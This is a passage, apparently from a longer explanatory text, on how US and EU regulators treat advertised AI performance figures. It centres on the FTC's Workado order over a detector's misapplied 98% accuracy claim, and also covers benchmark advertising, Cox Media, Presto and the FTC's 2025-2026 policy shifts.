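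Comparing ranks with sales wouldn't show whether a high rank attracts customers, because a better model should get both more votes and more customers. A researcher would need cases in which the rank changed and the product didn't. Maverick is one, since the downloadable model was the same before and after the Arena listed it in 32nd place, but the bad publicity could also have put people off. Near-ties would be more informative. When two new models are three points apart, luck largely decides which comes first. If the winners of many near-ties gained more customers than the runners-up, the rank would be the likely cause. The developers have the sales figures for this comparison, but none seems to have published it.

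## The Workado case: when an advertised accuracy figure must be proved

Nobody has shown that a high rank on Chatbot Arena brings in customers, but a regulator can act against an advertised number without such proof. US law requires a seller to have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it if the claim is likely to affect a buyer's choice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, an Arizona company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate.

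### Which accuracy figure Workado used

Customers pasted text into Workado's detector, which coloured each sentence red, orange or green by how likely it was that AI had written it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado offered limited use for free and, from September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use for $49 a month. It claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from sources such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

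Workado had not built or trained the model behind its detector. According to the model's Hugging Face page, it came from a bachelor's thesis by Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, two students in Norway who wanted to detect machine-written academic text. They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

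The students tested the model on texts they had kept out of its training, and published results for academic text and for other text. Workado used the academic figure. It promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, but never tested it on that kind of writing.

| Result | Academic text | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| All texts classified correctly | 98.3% | 74.5% at best |
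| AI-written texts detected | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human texts recognised as human (calculated) | about 97% | about 96% |

The last row assumes that people wrote half of the texts in each test, and that both figures for non-academic text come from the same test. If so, the model rarely mistook human writing for AI writing on either kind of text, but it missed nearly half of the AI-written marketing copy, articles and other non-academic text.

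The two figures people usually quote for this case, 98% and 53%, therefore measure different things. The complaint gives 53.2% as the share of AI-written texts that the model detected. The figure comparable to 98.3% is 74.5%. In a press release of April 2025, however, the FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also label half of all human-written texts as AI-written, whereas this model mislabelled about 4% of them.

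The comparison with a coin is fair for one type of customer. Accuracy depends on the share q of AI-written texts among those the customer submits:

accuracy = 0.532 · q + 0.958 · (1 − q)

A marketer who submits only AI-written copy has q = 1 and gets 53% accuracy. With an equal mix of AI-written and human-written text, accuracy is 74.5%. A teacher whose pupils wrote 90% of their essays themselves would get about 92%, although the detector would still miss almost half of the AI-written essays. The same model could therefore have three different accuracy figures, all below 98%.

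The students had also published a detector trained on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, which was closer to Workado's description. But they had not tested that one on marketing copy either.

### What the order requires

The FTC announced a proposed settlement with Workado in April 2025, and its *Decision and Order* is dated 21 August 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the date as 28 August. The order took effect when the FTC published it on its website, which may have been that day. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

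The order forbids Workado from making claims about how well any of its products detects AI-generated text or images unless the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The order doesn't require Workado to pay anything.

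Workado must also keep the records behind any claim, including the test data, the steps it took to keep test texts out of the training data, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses. Under Kane's approach, anyone who interprets a test score must provide similar support. Workado must also keep any tests and complaints that contradict a claim for five years after it last makes that claim. This makes selective reporting riskier, because the FTC can demand the unfavourable results.

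Within 180 days, Workado had to email its subscribers that the FTC had found no proof for its 98% accuracy claim. It must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more. The order lasts at least 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was enough. Independent testing alone would not have solved the problem, because the students were independent of Workado and had published the unfavourable results, but Workado used only the favourable one. Requiring Workado to publish its detector's efficacy on its website would have helped customers more, but the FTC rejected that proposal too.

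### How the FTC judges a claim

The FTC first works out what an advertisement conveys. Under its policy on deception (FTC, 1983), which it still applies, it considers the whole advertisement as a reasonable member of the intended audience would. It doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate small print may not correct the impression left by a false headline, since many readers look only at the headline.

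The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, because sellers probably advertise what they think buyers care about. Workado itself gave buyers a reason to care about accuracy by warning that flagged text might get worse grades from professors or a lower position in search results.

Finally, the seller needs a reasonable basis for the claim before publishing it. Under the FTC's policy on evidence (1984), a seller who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests that the phrase implies. If a claim implies no particular evidence, the amount required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A seller who advertises first and tests later has broken the law even if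 the tests confirm the claim, though the FTC often will not sue then.

Workado's order requires "competent and reliable evidence", while the general rule requires only a reasonable basis. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing, but would probably require information about how a model was trained and tested.

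### Three invented claims

Suppose a company sells a detector to schools as "98% accurate". A teacher would reasonably expect it to classify 98 of every 100 essays correctly, so the company needs to test it on school essays, including some written by the AI programs that pupils use. If it gets 490 of 500 such essays right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 96% to 99%, which seems a reasonable basis for the claim.

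Even a true figure could mislead the teacher. If AI had written only 10 of those 500 essays, a program that labelled every essay "human" would also get 490 right, making it 98% accurate even though it detected no AI writing. The advertisement would still be deceptive, because a teacher would expect a "98% accurate" detector to find AI-written essays. The company would have to report how many AI-written essays the detector catches and how many pupils' own essays it wrongly flags.

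Suppose a developer advertises "the most intelligent model". The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Without an agreed measure of intelligence, a buyer can hardly say what would make the claim false. But context can turn a boast into a factual claim. The FTC once rejected the puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other grossly exaggerated claims made buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior. If a developer prints "the most intelligent model" above a table of benchmark scores, readers may take it as a summary of the table. The developer would then need evidence that its model leads.

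The third claim is "scores 75% on benchmark X". At a minimum, the seller must have run the benchmark, or know that someone else did, and the score must come from the model on sale, not from a specially tuned version, as happened with Llama 4. Whether the seller needs more evidence depends on what else the advertisement conveys. In a technical table for software engineers, the claim probably conveys only the score. If the seller puts it next to a picture of an accountant and the words "ready for your books", the owner of a small shop could reasonably conclude that the model will do about three quarters of the shop's bookkeeping correctly. The seller would then need more evidence, because a benchmark score alone doesn't support that conclusion.

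An advertiser can also deceive by leaving things out. If 75% was the best of ten runs and the other nine were near 60%, the figure is true but customers will usually get less. The FTC would have to decide whether readers take the figure as typical. It can presume they do in a clear case, but otherwise it may need a survey or expert testimony.

The law treats precise figures more strictly than vague boasts because a figure implies a measurement, and most buyers have to rely on the seller for it. They can discount a boast on their own. The FTC is also more cautious about suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat customers. AI detectors are hard for buyers to judge, because people use them when they can't tell for themselves whether AI wrote a text.

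As a side effect, a cautious advertiser may replace a figure with an adjective, which is safer for the advertiser but less useful to the buyer. The FTC takes some account of this in its evidence policy by weighing the benefit of a true claim and the cost of proving it. A seller who accurately reports a modest test should therefore have little to fear, even if the test is imperfect.

### Cox Media and Presto

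Workado's detector detected some AI-written text, but in 2026 the FTC acted against a service that it alleged lacked the advertised ability altogether. Cox Media Group and two partners sold small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through people's phones and other devices and targeted local advertisements based on them. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, the FTC alleged that the companies simply resold lists of email addresses at a large markup, and that only a fraction of the people on the lists lived near the business paying for the service. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August, and the three companies must pay $930,000 in total, of which Cox owes $880,000.

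The FTC didn't need to compare accuracy figures here, because testing can't support a claim that a product does something it doesn't. Workado's case was harder and is more relevant to benchmark scores, because its 98.3% was a real result for a different kind of text.

Claims about AI can also mislead investors. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the commission found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no civil penalty.

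The useful measure for a restaurant would have been the share of orders that the system completed without help. Investors need the same figure because every order that requires a worker adds to Presto's costs and makes it harder for the company to expand. A restaurant might be happy with a service that secretly relied on people, as long as the orders were right, so a statement can mislead investors without harming customers.

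### Comparisons with a named rival

Many benchmark claims compare one model with another. In the United States, the FTC judges these comparisons by the same test as other advertising. In its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising*, the agency objects to industry codes that require more evidence for comparisons than for other claims.

A 2006 European Union directive sets special rules for advertisements that identify a competitor. The products must meet the same needs or serve the same purpose, and the advertiser must compare them objectively on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2006, in a dispute between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell readers where and how to check them. The United Kingdom adopted the same conditions in its 2008 regulations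 and has kept them since leaving the EU.

These conditions fit benchmark tables rather well. A developer that claims 75% against a rival's 60% on a public benchmark can make the comparison verifiable by disclosing the test conditions. A comparison on the developer's own secret test would be hard to defend. The requirement that features be representative also seems to cover selective reporting, such as running 20 benchmarks and publishing only the two on which the developer beat its rival. It is less clear how a court would treat a comparison in which both scores are correct but only one model ran with better software, as with OpenAI's higher figure on ARC-AGI-3.

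### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy changed just before the Workado order. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders, and to change or cancel any orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC announced that it had nevertheless approved the final order against Workado by a vote of 3–0.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Rytr's customers could use the tool to generate product reviews, and some had produced hundreds or thousands. The FTC's previous majority had argued that the tool gave customers the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering a review generator.

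The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons for the reversal. The original complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of any deception. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Since the FTC now saw no violation, it concluded that the original order protected nobody and burdened innovation. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against that order in 2024, arguing that makers of pencils and printers would be liable under the same theory.

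The reversal doesn't weaken the rule that Workado broke, because that rule covers a seller's claims about a tool and Rytr's case was about what customers might do with one. In the order that cleared Rytr, the FTC also promises further action against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites the case of DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a dual approach, with less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement over false claims about them.

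On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend the idea of deception to the design of AI systems. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that developers have marketed their systems as tools that give the best answer they can, so a developer that secretly steers answers towards another goal may be deceiving its users. Misrepresenting how often a system gives wrong answers can be a violation, though a wrong answer isn't necessarily one. That would apply to a developer that advertised an error rate measured on easy questions to customers who ask hard ones.

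The proposal is partly aimed at state laws, particularly Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC (2026) thinks may force developers to alter their models' output for ideological reasons. Proof is also a problem, because models give different answers to the same question. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test to separate an honest mistake from deliberate steering. The comment period ended on 31 July, and when PYMNTS reported on the proposal afterwards, the FTC had not said when it might adopt a final version.

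None of these cases concerns a benchmark score for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), and it is unclear whether any regulator has acted over such a score. The FTC could do so under its existing rules. Its easiest case would be against a developer that advertised one model's score but sold a different model. A correct score with the test conditions in a footnote would be harder to challenge, especially in advertising aimed at engineers, whom the FTC would expect to know that such conditions matter.
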